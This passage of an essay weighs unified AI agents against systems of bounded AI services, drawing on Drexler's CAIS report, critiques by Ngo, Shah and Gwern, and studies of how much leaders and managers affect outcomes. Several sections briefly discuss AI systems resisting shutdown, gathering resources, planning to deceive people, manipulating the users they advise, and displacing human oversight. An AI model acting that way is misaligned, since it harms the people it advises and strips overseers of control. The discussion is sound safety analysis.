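# Unified AI agents versus systems of AI services: which would be more powerful, and what human organisations can tell us

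## Unified agents, AI services and what "more powerful" means

A unified agent is one AI system that plans, decides and acts across many kinds of task in pursuit of a goal. An AI service does a single bounded job, such as translating a document, and then stops. Enough services combined might do everything a unified agent could, and researchers who study the long-term risks of AI disagree about which design would be more powerful. The dispute took its present form with *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report proposed that a growing collection of services could provide general intelligence without an all-purpose agent at the centre.

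Both sides of the debate use human organisations as evidence. A company of ten thousand employees can build aircraft that no employee could build alone, but its employees also spend a lot of time coordinating their work in meetings.

### The basic terms

Designers of both kinds of system now mostly start with a language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often a little shorter than a word. Each token takes computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much work a system has done. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. Anything outside the context, such as a message nobody forwarded, has no effect on what the model writes next. A foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks, so the same model can draft a contract or, with new instructions,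 debug a website.

In most of the literature, "agent" loosely means a program that works in a loop. It picks a step towards a goal, carries it out (by running code or sending an email, for example), checks the result and picks the next step. The discussion forum LessWrong defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The definition contrasts this with an agent that has artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any mental task that people can do) and pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period.

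This definition limits a system's job but not what it knows. Drexler gives the example of a superb translation system, which might draw on psychology, chemistry and engineering but would still take in one text, put out another and be finished. The definition also covers some things that most people would call agents, such as a program that learns a game by trial and error in rounds that each come to an end.

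A system of services needs an orchestrator, a component that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trend, and A turns the results into a summary. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis, which none of the agents can do alone.

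That conclusion holds only if the members are as limited as they are in the example. If B, C and D are the same general model with different tools switched on, one of them with all the tools might do just as well. Splitting the work also requires coordination, which takes extra time and computation and loses information.

### Three questions inside one

"One agent or many services?" sounds like a single choice, but it bundles together three.

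The number of decision-makers is one of them, and it is awkward to count in software. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, note that a single superintelligent system could consist of millions of instances running in parallel. It is reasonable to count these as one decision-maker if a central instance gathers the information and directs the rest, but not if the instances bargain with each other through prices. A group can also start to behave as a decision-maker in its own right, with aims that none of its members hold, as a fully automated corporation might.

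Components also differ in how general they are. A chess engine only plays chess, while a foundation model will attempt nearly any task that someone can put into words. Goals can have an end point, like translating a manual, or be open-ended, like increasing a firm's market share.

These properties vary independently. A foundation model translating one manual is a single, very general decision-maker with a goal that lasts a minute. A thermostat is also a single decision-maker, but it is very narrow, and it keeps the room at twenty degrees for as long as it is running. So a researcher who shows that general models outperform narrow ones has not shown that one running model outperforms fifty, and neither result would settle whether anyone should give a system an open-ended goal.

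The older picture of the dispute hid this, because the answers seemed to come in two bundles, either one general agent with an open-ended goal or many narrow tools with bounded ones. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post from more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that foundation models upset the picture the report seemed to give, in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. The post allows that Drexler may never have intended that picture. His account probably didn't depend on it, because he defines services by what they deliver and leaves open how anyone builds them, so a copy of a general model with a bounded job counts as a service.

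This is an unusual service, though, because it is as general as a unified agent but has the task of a narrow tool, and there may be a thousand copies of it. Many current systems look like this. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's AI collectives as often superficial, because the "specialist" is a general model with a different prompt or different material in its context. They say the gains often come from doing things in parallel rather than from specialising. They leave open whether that will last, and whether a group of identical models can achieve the synergy that people with different skills achieve.

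### One product launch, three designs

Suppose a small company wants to launch a bicycle lamp in Germany and France by 1 March. Somebody has to set a price, place the factory order, check the traffic rules in both countries, write the product page in two languages and make the adverts.

In one version the company gives all of this to a single agent, along with a bank account, an email address and the instruction to make the lamp a success. The agent reads the German rules and learns that they forbid the lamp's flashing mode. It then changes the factory order, rewrites the product page and cuts the flashing lamp from the advert. Everything it has learned is in the same context, so it doesn't need to send messages that could go astray. But it does one thing at a time, its context fills up, and its instruction doesn't require it to stop on 2 March.

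In another version, a human manager buys specialist services for translation, demand forecasts, regulations and advertising images. Each service returns its result and stops. The regulations service flags the lamp's flashing mode, but the advertising service only handles images, so it keeps producing pictures of a flashing lamp until the manager tells it to change them. She makes every important decision, so the launch can move only as fast as she can respond to the results.

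The last version uses copies of one foundation model. One copy acts as orchestrator and writes a brief for each of eight others, which take the roles of pricing analyst, German lawyer, French copywriter and so on. They all start on Monday morning. By noon the lawyer copy has found the problem with the flashing mode and reported it to the orchestrator, which then has to work out which other copies to tell. Meanwhile the copy making the advertisements has finished a video that opens on a flashing lamp. Unlike the specialist image service, this copy could have read the German traffic rules, but they weren't in its context.

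| Design | Who decides | Each component | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent | General | Open-ended, as the company phrased it |
| Specialist services | The human manager | Narrow | Bounded for each service; the manager's own aim may not be |
| Copies of one model | Mostly the orchestrator | General | Bounded for each copy; for the whole, whatever the orchestrator's instructions set |

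The system in the bottom-right cell is hard to classify, because changing one line of the orchestrator's instructions can move it most of the way from a collection of services to a unified agent. If the company tells the orchestrator to launch by 1 March, spend no more than €40,000 and then stop, the whole system does bounded work. If the company tells it to keep sales growing, the whole system has an open-ended goal, even though each copy still has a small job with a clear end.

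### What "more powerful" could mean

Even if all three versions get the lamp into the shops, people who ask which design is the most powerful may be making quite different comparisons.

"More powerful" can mean getting better results from the same resources. Testing this requires a matched budget, a comparison in which the single agent and the team may use the same amount of a stated resource. The choice of resource matters because a team could finish sooner than a single agent while using five times as many tokens. When the budget is set in tokens, coordination counts against the team, since every message between copies uses tokens that could have gone into the work. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether adding agents uses computation more or less efficiently than making a single model larger. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of agents over one ever-larger model, concedes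 that there is still no theoretical proof that such systems are superior overall.

The comparison changes when resources are plentiful or time is short. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* argues that falling prices justify using many more tokens on a task, and that agents working in parallel can use them without keeping the user waiting much longer. It also acknowledges that splitting a task among parallel agents is hard. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* uses a large accounting firm to illustrate how a group can do mental work faster than one person. The accountants only need to be competent for this to be true. A hundred of them will file far more tax returns in a week than one brilliant auditor, but they may still miss fraud that she would have caught.

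One design could also be more powerful in the sense that it beats the other, by taking its customers or by overpowering it outright, and this depends on more than the quality of its work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models cost too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often settle for cheaper ones that are good enough, and an economy of specialised agents develops to meet that demand. If they are right about the prices, services could take most of the market even if they lost every head-to-head test on hard problems. As for open conflict, Drexler contends that security services built from AI could safely constrain general agents that came along later, even superintelligent ones. Whether they could depends heavily on which systems exist first and what hardware they control, and we can learn little about either from a test score on a fixed budget.

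### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence, and much of the later debate uses his terms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom compares the difference between it and a human mind to the gap between people and other animals.

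Speed and quality superintelligence are defined relative to a human mind, while collective superintelligence has to outperform every existing cognitive system, including large organisations. A corporation therefore doesn't qualify as a collective superintelligence just because it outperforms any one person. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes corporations as closest to the collective form but still short of it.

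Bostrom also distinguished what each form can do directly from what it can do eventually. A collective does best on work that can be split into parallel pieces. But any of the forms could eventually create the others, so all of them could eventually do the same things. On this view, one design's advantage on today's tasks might be temporary, though even a temporary advantage could decide who gets to build what comes next.

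*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, goes further and suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. The collective has to divide the task and spend effort on communication, and each of its members is slower than the single fast mind. For example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide raises the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

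The guide's argument depends heavily on the word "comparable". A company can run ten times as many copies of a model by renting more machines, but getting a single copy to think ten times as fast is much harder. In practice the choice is often between one copy and many copies, all at today's speed, and the guide's argument doesn't cover that case.

Bostrom's categories don't correspond to the two designs either, because a unified agent might be merely fast or might run as a million copies of itself. Genewein and colleagues avoid the counting problem by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of people. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

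### Where the danger would come from

The answer affects where people should look for catastrophic risk. If a unified agent outperforms everything else, the main worry is the agent's goals. Drexler links the classic fears, such as a system that protects itself from shutdown or gathers resources, to final goals of indefinite scope, so he puts great weight on keeping tasks bounded. The developers would at least have one system to test before release. If many systems together are more powerful, the harm could come from collusion or failed coordination among agents that each passed their own tests. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most current safety methods assume a single powerful system, that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome, and that a network could reach general intelligence without anyone recognising it straight away. Copies of one model raise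 both worries, because they share the original's flaws and testing one copy won't show how a thousand behave when they exchange messages.

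## Drexler's 2019 proposal and the case for a unified agent

When Drexler published his report, most writers on superintelligence assumed that it would arise in a single machine. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers mostly pictured a program that rewrites itself, becomes more intelligent with each revision and pursues its own goals throughout. Drexler agrees that AI could eventually improve AI very quickly, but he thinks this process would not naturally involve a program that rewrites itself.

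### How the services model works

Drexler starts from how people make AI systems. Research and development consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs, designing chips and trying out prototypes. None of these jobs requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually take over any human task, a bit at a time, then it can take over the remaining human parts of AI research in the same way. By 2017 programs were discovering better network designs, although researchers still had to define the range of designs to search.

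Each new tool then speeds up work on the next ones, without any program having to modify itself. One system devises a better training method, another uses it to train a translator, and the translator goes out to customers and stays unchanged until the next release. This separation of learning from work is hard to picture because a human brain does both together. Drexler imagines an expert who has taken a drug that prevents her from forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and nobody would call her unintelligent. A released AI system can likewise keep working indefinitely without learning from what it does.

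The collection of services becomes general because one of the services is making new ones. Drexler sketches a way to organise this with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that place similar things close together. The system turns a request into an embedding and looks for the services nearest to it. If none is near enough, the request goes to a slower service that adapts or trains a model for the new task. If that fails, it goes to an even slower service that does broader research and uses more resources. The lookup was already practical when Drexler wrote. He cites an algorithm, used by Alibaba to recommend products, that could find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. It is harder to say whether a request like "make this bicycle lamp a success" can be given a useful embedding.

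In Drexler's proposal, agents are one kind of product. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, so most people would call it an agent, but it doesn't learn alone. If a developer collects data from N cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. When one car makes a new kind of mistake and the developer corrects it promptly, the others may never make it. Drexler argues that a car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete.

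### What "no compelling value" means

Drexler then claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", which is the claim his critics attack most. People want results from AI, such as a finished spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem, and no single result requires every ability. A unified agent that could produce all of these results would need the machinery for each, the machinery to coordinate them, and the equivalent of an AI research laboratory to improve itself. Putting all this in one system doesn't make it easier to build, and makes it harder to test because engineers can't take out the part that predicts human approval and examine it separately.

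Drexler's claim concerns only agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, so showing that agents are useful doesn't refute it. He expects many useful agents with bounded tasks. He also thinks people will probably build self-modifying agents with open-ended goals unless someone actively prevents it, partly because building AGI is such an old dream. He accepts that advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

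Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively the "G" in AGI, so anything a unified agent could do falls within the scope of comprehensive services. This is fine as a definition, but it leaves a weakness in the proposal because it doesn't cover cost or speed. A system that did everything a unified agent could do, at three times the price and a week later, would still be comprehensive. Most of the objections to the proposal concern these differences in cost and speed.

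Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, set out the fullest list of these objections after several conversations with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he disputes the idea that services would stay competitive once such an AGI exists.

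### Tasks that don't split cleanly

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to split among services is the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo doesn't see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea like that, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays. A summary would leave out something the writing service later turned out to need, and if the writing showed that the idea was wrong, the correction would have to go back to the service that had supplied it.

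The flashing bicycle lamp was a mild case of the same problem, because the copy making the advertisement needed only one more fact. In an essay, nearly every sentence can change what belongs in the others.

The best reply is that, on Drexler's definition, one service can understand the idea and write the whole essay, provided that it stops when it has finished. Drexler argues that the work in larger jobs already comes in clusters. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and it would gain little from merging the chemist's daily work with the accountant's. The person who coordinates these specialists needs only a small part of what each of them knows.

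Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the model with both men, suspects that the clusters reflect human limits. On his view, chemistry and accounting look like separate subjects because nobody can hold enough of both in mind to notice the connections. He says he doesn't know how to argue for this any further. His hunch is fair, but chemistry and accounting seem a poor test of it. Two engineers designing the wing and the engine of one aircraft would be a better test, because one engineer's decision about weight or shape can upset the other's work.

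If Ngo is right, a unified agent gets better results than a team of services from the same resources on tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another. His argument implies nothing about work that splits into independent parts, such as processing a pile of tax returns. An experimenter could test his claim by giving one system and a team of services the same number of tokens for highly interdependent tasks, such as writing essays. If the team's essays were as good, even when the central idea had to change halfway through, that would count against his claim. Ngo and Shah both came to see how well tasks decompose as central to their disagreement, but neither had measured it.

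### Who designs the connections

Ngo doubts that people can draw the boundaries between modules well, though he doesn't object to modules themselves. In Drexler's model each service performs a known task, so someone has to specify, or at least understand, what each part does and what passes between the parts. Ngo thinks this would be very uncompetitive, because researchers aren't clever enough to work out the best internal structure for a mind. He points to end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result and the system learns the intermediate stages. Even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019, this approach was beating systems with human-designed stages.

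Shah drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems overtook earlier structured ones. He claimed that for any particular task, an integrated system will outperform a structured one once it has enough data, computation and model capacity. With less of these, the structured system tends to do better, and it also copes better with situations that differ from its training.

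Two years later he added that harder tasks need more data and computation before the integrated system outperforms the structured one. On this view, structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage at any given time, while integrated systems take over the tasks that were the most complex a few years earlier. He expected this pattern to continue until AI was a little beyond human level.

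Drexler replies that a general system has many ends, so it isn't obvious what training it "end to end" would mean. He asks why anyone would expect witty conversation and skilful driving to come from one undifferentiated training process. Foundation models have weakened this reply, because training them on broad data turned out to teach them many different tasks at once.

Drexler's point about rare events has held up better. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds. A separate component that models people can learn about this behaviour wherever it is common, and the driving system can then use what that component has learned.

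Services can also learn their own connections. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts developed their specialities during training rather than being assigned them. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Drexler rightly takes this as evidence for the division of labour.

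It also raises some difficulty for Drexler, who hopes that engineers will be able to monitor a system of services by examining what passes between the parts. The developers trained the manager and the experts as one system, and the experts settled on odd mixtures of grammar and meaning that no human manager would have thought of. The more the parts learn a code of their own, the less engineers will be able to understand what passes between them.

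So this argument supports integration mainly when data and computation are plentiful. Shah was confident that integrated systems would perform better, but much less sure that they would also pursue long-term goals, since an opaque system might still do one bounded job. If a designed pipeline kept its lead on a fixed task while everyone's computing budget grew a hundredfold, that would be evidence against Shah and Ngo on performance.

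### Shared abilities and lumpy tasks

People use largely the same mental abilities for most tasks. Ngo expects this to be true of AI services too, in which case combining them would be cheaper than building the same abilities into each one. For example, a legal service and a pricing service both have to read carefully and think through consequences. A combined system could also learn new tasks quickly, as people do, so its owners wouldn't have to keep retraining it. By that stage, he says, it would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about and would no longer look like a service.

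In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson reads Drexler as claiming that tasks aren't very lumpy, meaning that useful work comes in many small pieces that separate suppliers can deliver. Hanson's own earlier argument against a sudden takeover by one AI concerned how lumpy innovation is, meaning how far progress arrives in a few huge jumps. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. Smooth progress could still lead to a few very large, all-purpose systems if those were the cheapest way to do the work, and a sudden breakthrough could improve thousands of narrow tools at once.

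Hanson also compares the fear of a few giant AI agents to Marx's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. The comparison suggests that the right size for an AI system, like that for a firm, may vary by industry, though it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

Drexler can reply to Ngo that services may share an ability without merging. Fifty services can use the same reading component, just as many programs can use the same spelling checker, and each improvement to that component then reaches all of them. Fast learning can also belong to the service that develops other services rather than to every product, so a translation system doesn't need to be able to learn accountancy.

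That works well when new tasks arrive now and then, but less well when the job consists of dealing with surprises. The company selling bicycle lamps might face a customs strike on Monday, a faulty battery on Tuesday and a lawsuit on Wednesday. A unified agent can adapt while it works, whereas a system of narrow services has to detect that it lacks a service, order one and wait for it. Drexler says the services that fill such gaps take more time and resources the first time they are used.

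Using a foundation model for each bounded job removes much of the delay, because every copy already has the shared abilities. But then Ngo's argument is only a reason to prefer general components to narrow ones because they cost less, though lower costs could also win customers. If buyers kept choosing specialised models for most work even after general ones became cheap, it would be hard to maintain that shared abilities are decisive.

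### The component that combines the services

Even if the tasks can be split among good services, something still has to choose which services to call, put them in order and decide what to do when their results conflict. Ngo argues that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would probably also have to run for a very long time to monitor complicated plans as they unfold. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

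Drexler uses an example from engineering design to show how he would avoid this. A conversational system discusses with the client what to build and turns the answers into a rough concept. Another component turns the concept into technical specifications. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, while a library stores good designs for later use. People compare the results and choose a design. Each component has a limited task, and none is tasked with getting the design built.

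The example is convincing because human engineers organise design work in much the same way. It doesn't settle the matter, though, because the stages of engineering design are well known, so the people who build the system can fix most of the coordination in advance. For an unfamiliar project, someone has to work out the stages first, and that is the planning Ngo has in mind.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. Shah's own example combined two bounded services, a plan maker that thinks for an hour and hands over a plan, and a plan executor that carries out the next step. He first claimed that this combination wouldn't develop dangerous subgoals, such as deceiving people who might interfere. He withdrew the claim when another researcher pointed out that a plan to cure cancer could involve deceiving people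 however briefly the planner had run. The subgoals would be in the plan instead of in the planner. Shah still thought this would be easier to deal with because a person can read a plan before anyone carries it out, but that check works only as long as someone reads the plans.

This argument concludes that a competitive system of services would have something very like a unified agent at its centre, able to use all the other services. It doesn't show that a unified agent would do better work than services. Having such an agent at the centre matters most for power in open conflict, where it is important who can direct everything at once. Drexler partly agrees, writing that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

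Ngo would have to reconsider his argument if a series of short-lived planners, each with only part of the information, could run an unfamiliar project for a year as well as one continuous planner.

### The executive who adds nothing

Ngo describes a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Eventually she can't improve on the work of either, so the company no longer needs her. He expects the narrow systems to consolidate into one that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

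*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, uses arithmetic to reach a similar conclusion. It argues against "tool AI", an older proposal in which AI only supplies information and people take all the actions. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people take up a share h of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In a trading firm where human oversight takes half the time, even infinitely fast software would only double the speed. As the software gets faster, the human share of the remaining time grows, and so does the gain from removing the human.

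Gwern's strongest example is advanced chess, in which people play with help from a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and since then people have contributed mostly by preparing openings.

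Drexler accepts that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. He argues that strategy is different because it leaves time to think. He adds that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person a set of excellent options. Even in a hurry, the person could scan the list and choose by intuition. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response. In basic AI research, people could set objectives and watch for trouble from outside the process without slowing it down.

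This is a good answer to Gwern's arithmetic, but it does little to help Ngo's chief executive, who has nothing to add however quickly she works. Shah compared her position to his own when he uses Google Maps. He nearly always follows the directions but checks that they don't send him down a closed road. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the chief executive and the human would be the board of directors. That seems right, and people would keep some power, since a board can dismiss an executive, but they would be far from making the strategic decisions.

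The person choosing also depends on an honest list of options. Drexler proposes training an adviser to maximise only v, the expected value of the result if she follows its advice, so that it gains nothing by manipulating her. If developers instead train it to maximise p × v, where p is the probability that she follows the advice, they reward it for raising p, which it can do through manipulation. He admits that competition may undermine this approach, because advisers can win customers by being appealing.

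The pressure to remove people is strong wherever one firm can take another's customers, and stronger still in war. This suggests that AI systems without people would be more powerful, in the sense of beating rivals. It gives much less support to the unified agent, because forty services with no human among them would be just as quick as one agent. Ngo's consolidation into a single agent is a further step, and is likely only if the earlier arguments about tangled tasks and shared abilities hold. Evidence against the pressure would be firms that keep a real human veto and stay competitive for years with rivals that have given it up, in a business where the AI's judgment is plainly better.

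### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's second, more original argument is that a system that can act will also become more intelligent, because it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Many language and image models already choose which parts of their input get the most computation. In active learning, a system chooses which examples to have labelled. On one simple textbook problem, reducing the error rate to ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε when they arrive at random, but proportional to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them, much as one can find a number by halving the range with each guess. For an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors, the learner needs about ten examples instead of about a thousand.

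The Go program AlphaGo is a larger example. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the human games. By contrast, a system that could only study a collection of random robot arm movements would learn hardly anything about gripping, because the collection would contain almost no successful grips.

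Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose not to act, which makes it a tool, and it will be better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof therefore compares the best that each design could achieve and leaves open which would perform better on the same budget.

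Drexler could use the same proof in reverse. Comprehensive services include agents, so they can do anything an agent can do by calling on one. Because each side defines its preferred system to include the other, neither proof shows which would be more powerful.

Gwern's examples are more informative, and most of them would count as services. Playing a game of Go, which ends with a clear winner, and choosing which photograph to label next are both bounded jobs. Gwern also imagines a company such as Google taking in customers' data, automatically designing a network for each customer and applying what it learned from thousands of earlier ones. This is very nearly Drexler's service for making new services. Gwern's argument works against AI that only answers questions from a fixed set of data, but Drexler's services can run experiments and collect data whenever their task calls for it.

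One remaining difference worth testing is that a unified agent has access to its overall goal, so it can look for exactly the information its current plan lacks. A separate data-collecting service depends on a request, which may describe that need poorly. Ngo expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, because their internal structure is more efficient and they would do more to improve themselves. Shah saw no strong argument either way about structure, but he accepted that services would improve themselves only as far as people directed them to, and that people can be slow and cautious.

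If Gwern and Ngo are right, a unified agent would learn more than a system of services from the same data and computation, and its lead would grow over time. If separate research services with the same computing budget improved AI as fast as an agent directing its own training, that would be evidence against both their views.

### Is Ngo's dilemma a real one?

Ngo sums up his case as what seems to be a dilemma. A more powerful service is harder to make safe, but "the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine them" into something that can compete with a unified agent.

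But these are only trends. Services get harder to make safe as they become more powerful, and harder to combine as they become weaker. Both trends could hold and still leave a middle range where services are safe enough to trust and strong enough to work well together. Ngo's arguments don't rule out this range, so they don't turn the trade-off into a dilemma. Whether the range exists probably varies from one task to another.

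"Powerful" is also ambiguous in that sentence. It can mean that a service is very good at its task or that the task is very broad. Drexler's superhuman translator is extremely good at a narrow task, and there is no obvious reason why making it better at translation would lead it to do anything else. But the overseer has to be capable for the system to be competitive, and its task has to be broad because it directs everything else, so the dilemma is close to a real one in its case.

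Foundation models add to this problem. A copy that understands the whole project is easy to combine with others, but that understanding also makes it hard to be sure what the copy will do. Calling it a service doesn't help much. Ngo worries that Drexler has replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of a service. For example, a strategic planner's ten-year task is bounded, but it is long enough for the planner to benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

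### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues revived the services picture in *Distributional AGI Safety*, under the name "patchwork AGI". They hypothesise that general ability may first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, like the four that produced the financial report.

The hypothesis is about what arrives first, and the critics Ngo and Shah both found it plausible that services would come before a unified superhuman agent. The case for the patchwork rests largely on price, so it supports the view that a patchwork would be more powerful in the sense of winning the market. It doesn't answer Ngo's claim that a unified agent would do better on problems whose parts are closely connected, or Shah's claim that integrated systems eventually take over each task.

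A patchwork of agents is less comforting than Drexler's picture. Drexler expects people to guide the development of services and keep the strategic decisions, whereas the agents in a patchwork deal directly with one another, and the whole may take shape without anyone having designed it. Keeping each agent's task small wouldn't be enough to control such a group, so Tomašev and colleagues propose confining the agents to controlled markets, which they call sandbox economies, where overseers can audit transactions and agents build up reputations.

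Even if groups of agents reached general ability first, the hypothesis would still be doubtful if a single member, given all the tools and enough time, could do everything its group could.

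## Exceptional individuals: what leaders, founders and scientists show

People sometimes outdo groups with far more resources. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with about $1,000 from their bicycle shop. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a staff and $50,000 from the US War Department, but his aeroplane crashed into the Potomac nine days before theirs flew.

Admirers of exceptional leaders, founders and scientists usually credit their drive and the coherence of their plans. The Wright brothers spent four years on one problem, knew every part of the machine and needed nobody's approval to change it. If that is why they succeeded, a unified agent might have the same advantage over a system of services. It would have the whole plan in one context, and it wouldn't get tired or lose interest.

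The comparison is reasonable, but a success story can't show how much the person contributed. Without the Wright brothers, somebody else might have flown in 1904. Economists have therefore looked for cases where the person in charge changes while everything else stays much the same.

### National leaders who died in office

A country may grow quickly under one president and slowly under the next for reasons unrelated to either of them. Growth can also affect who holds office, because leaders are more likely to lose power when the economy does badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided these problems by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated,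 and they had usable growth figures for 57 of the rest.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They tested whether growth changed in either direction by more than it normally does in that country, because the death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it.

If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken divided the squared change in average growth at each leader's death by this amount and averaged the results. This average, which they call J, was 1.31, whereas it should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to the quality of the next, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by θ, where θ² = (J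 − 1)σ²/5. With σ at 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points. After ten years, a country with such a leader would be about 16% richer than under an average one.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would turn up about 6% of the time on one of the two statistical tests and about 2% on the other. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused the changes.

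The effect came from autocracies. J was 1.62 for 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, and 1.00 for 22 democratic leaders, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine regimes without political parties and undetectable in the fifteen with them, though both groups are very small.

So one person can change a whole economy's growth when nobody can stop him. But a driven leader with a coherent plan sometimes held growth back. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. The study measures how much leaders differ from one another, so it can't show whether concentrated power gives better results on average, but it suggests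 that concentrating power makes the results depend more on who holds it.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, checked the finding with a method that doesn't rely on deaths. They kept the length of every leader's term but shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served. If leaders matter, growth should match the true terms better than the shuffled ones. It did in all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles, and the implied effect was again about 1.5 points a year. Like Jones and Olken, they found little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies. They suggest that democracies may select good leaders more consistently, so their leaders would differ less.

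Berry and Fowler also point out that a leader's sudden death might itself disrupt an economy, even if the old and new leaders were equally able. Jones and Olken had tried to rule this out by ignoring the first year or two after each death, and their results mostly held up. The shuffling method is much less sensitive to such disruption and gives nearly the same answer, so the disruption probably isn't a serious problem.

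### Managers who change firms

Founders and chief executives are more like the people in the stories. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If a manager's first firm bought many competitors while she was there, and her second firm started doing the same after she arrived, the habit seems to belong to her rather than to either firm.

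To measure this, Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for each firm's usual behaviour, the year and changes in things like the firm's size. They then checked how much more of the variation they could explain by adding the managers' identities. The share explained rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 72% to 77% for return on assets (profit relative to what a firm owns). Most of the increase for acquisitions came from managers below the chief executive, mainly heads of divisions and chief operating officers, which fits poorly with the idea of one exceptional person at the top.

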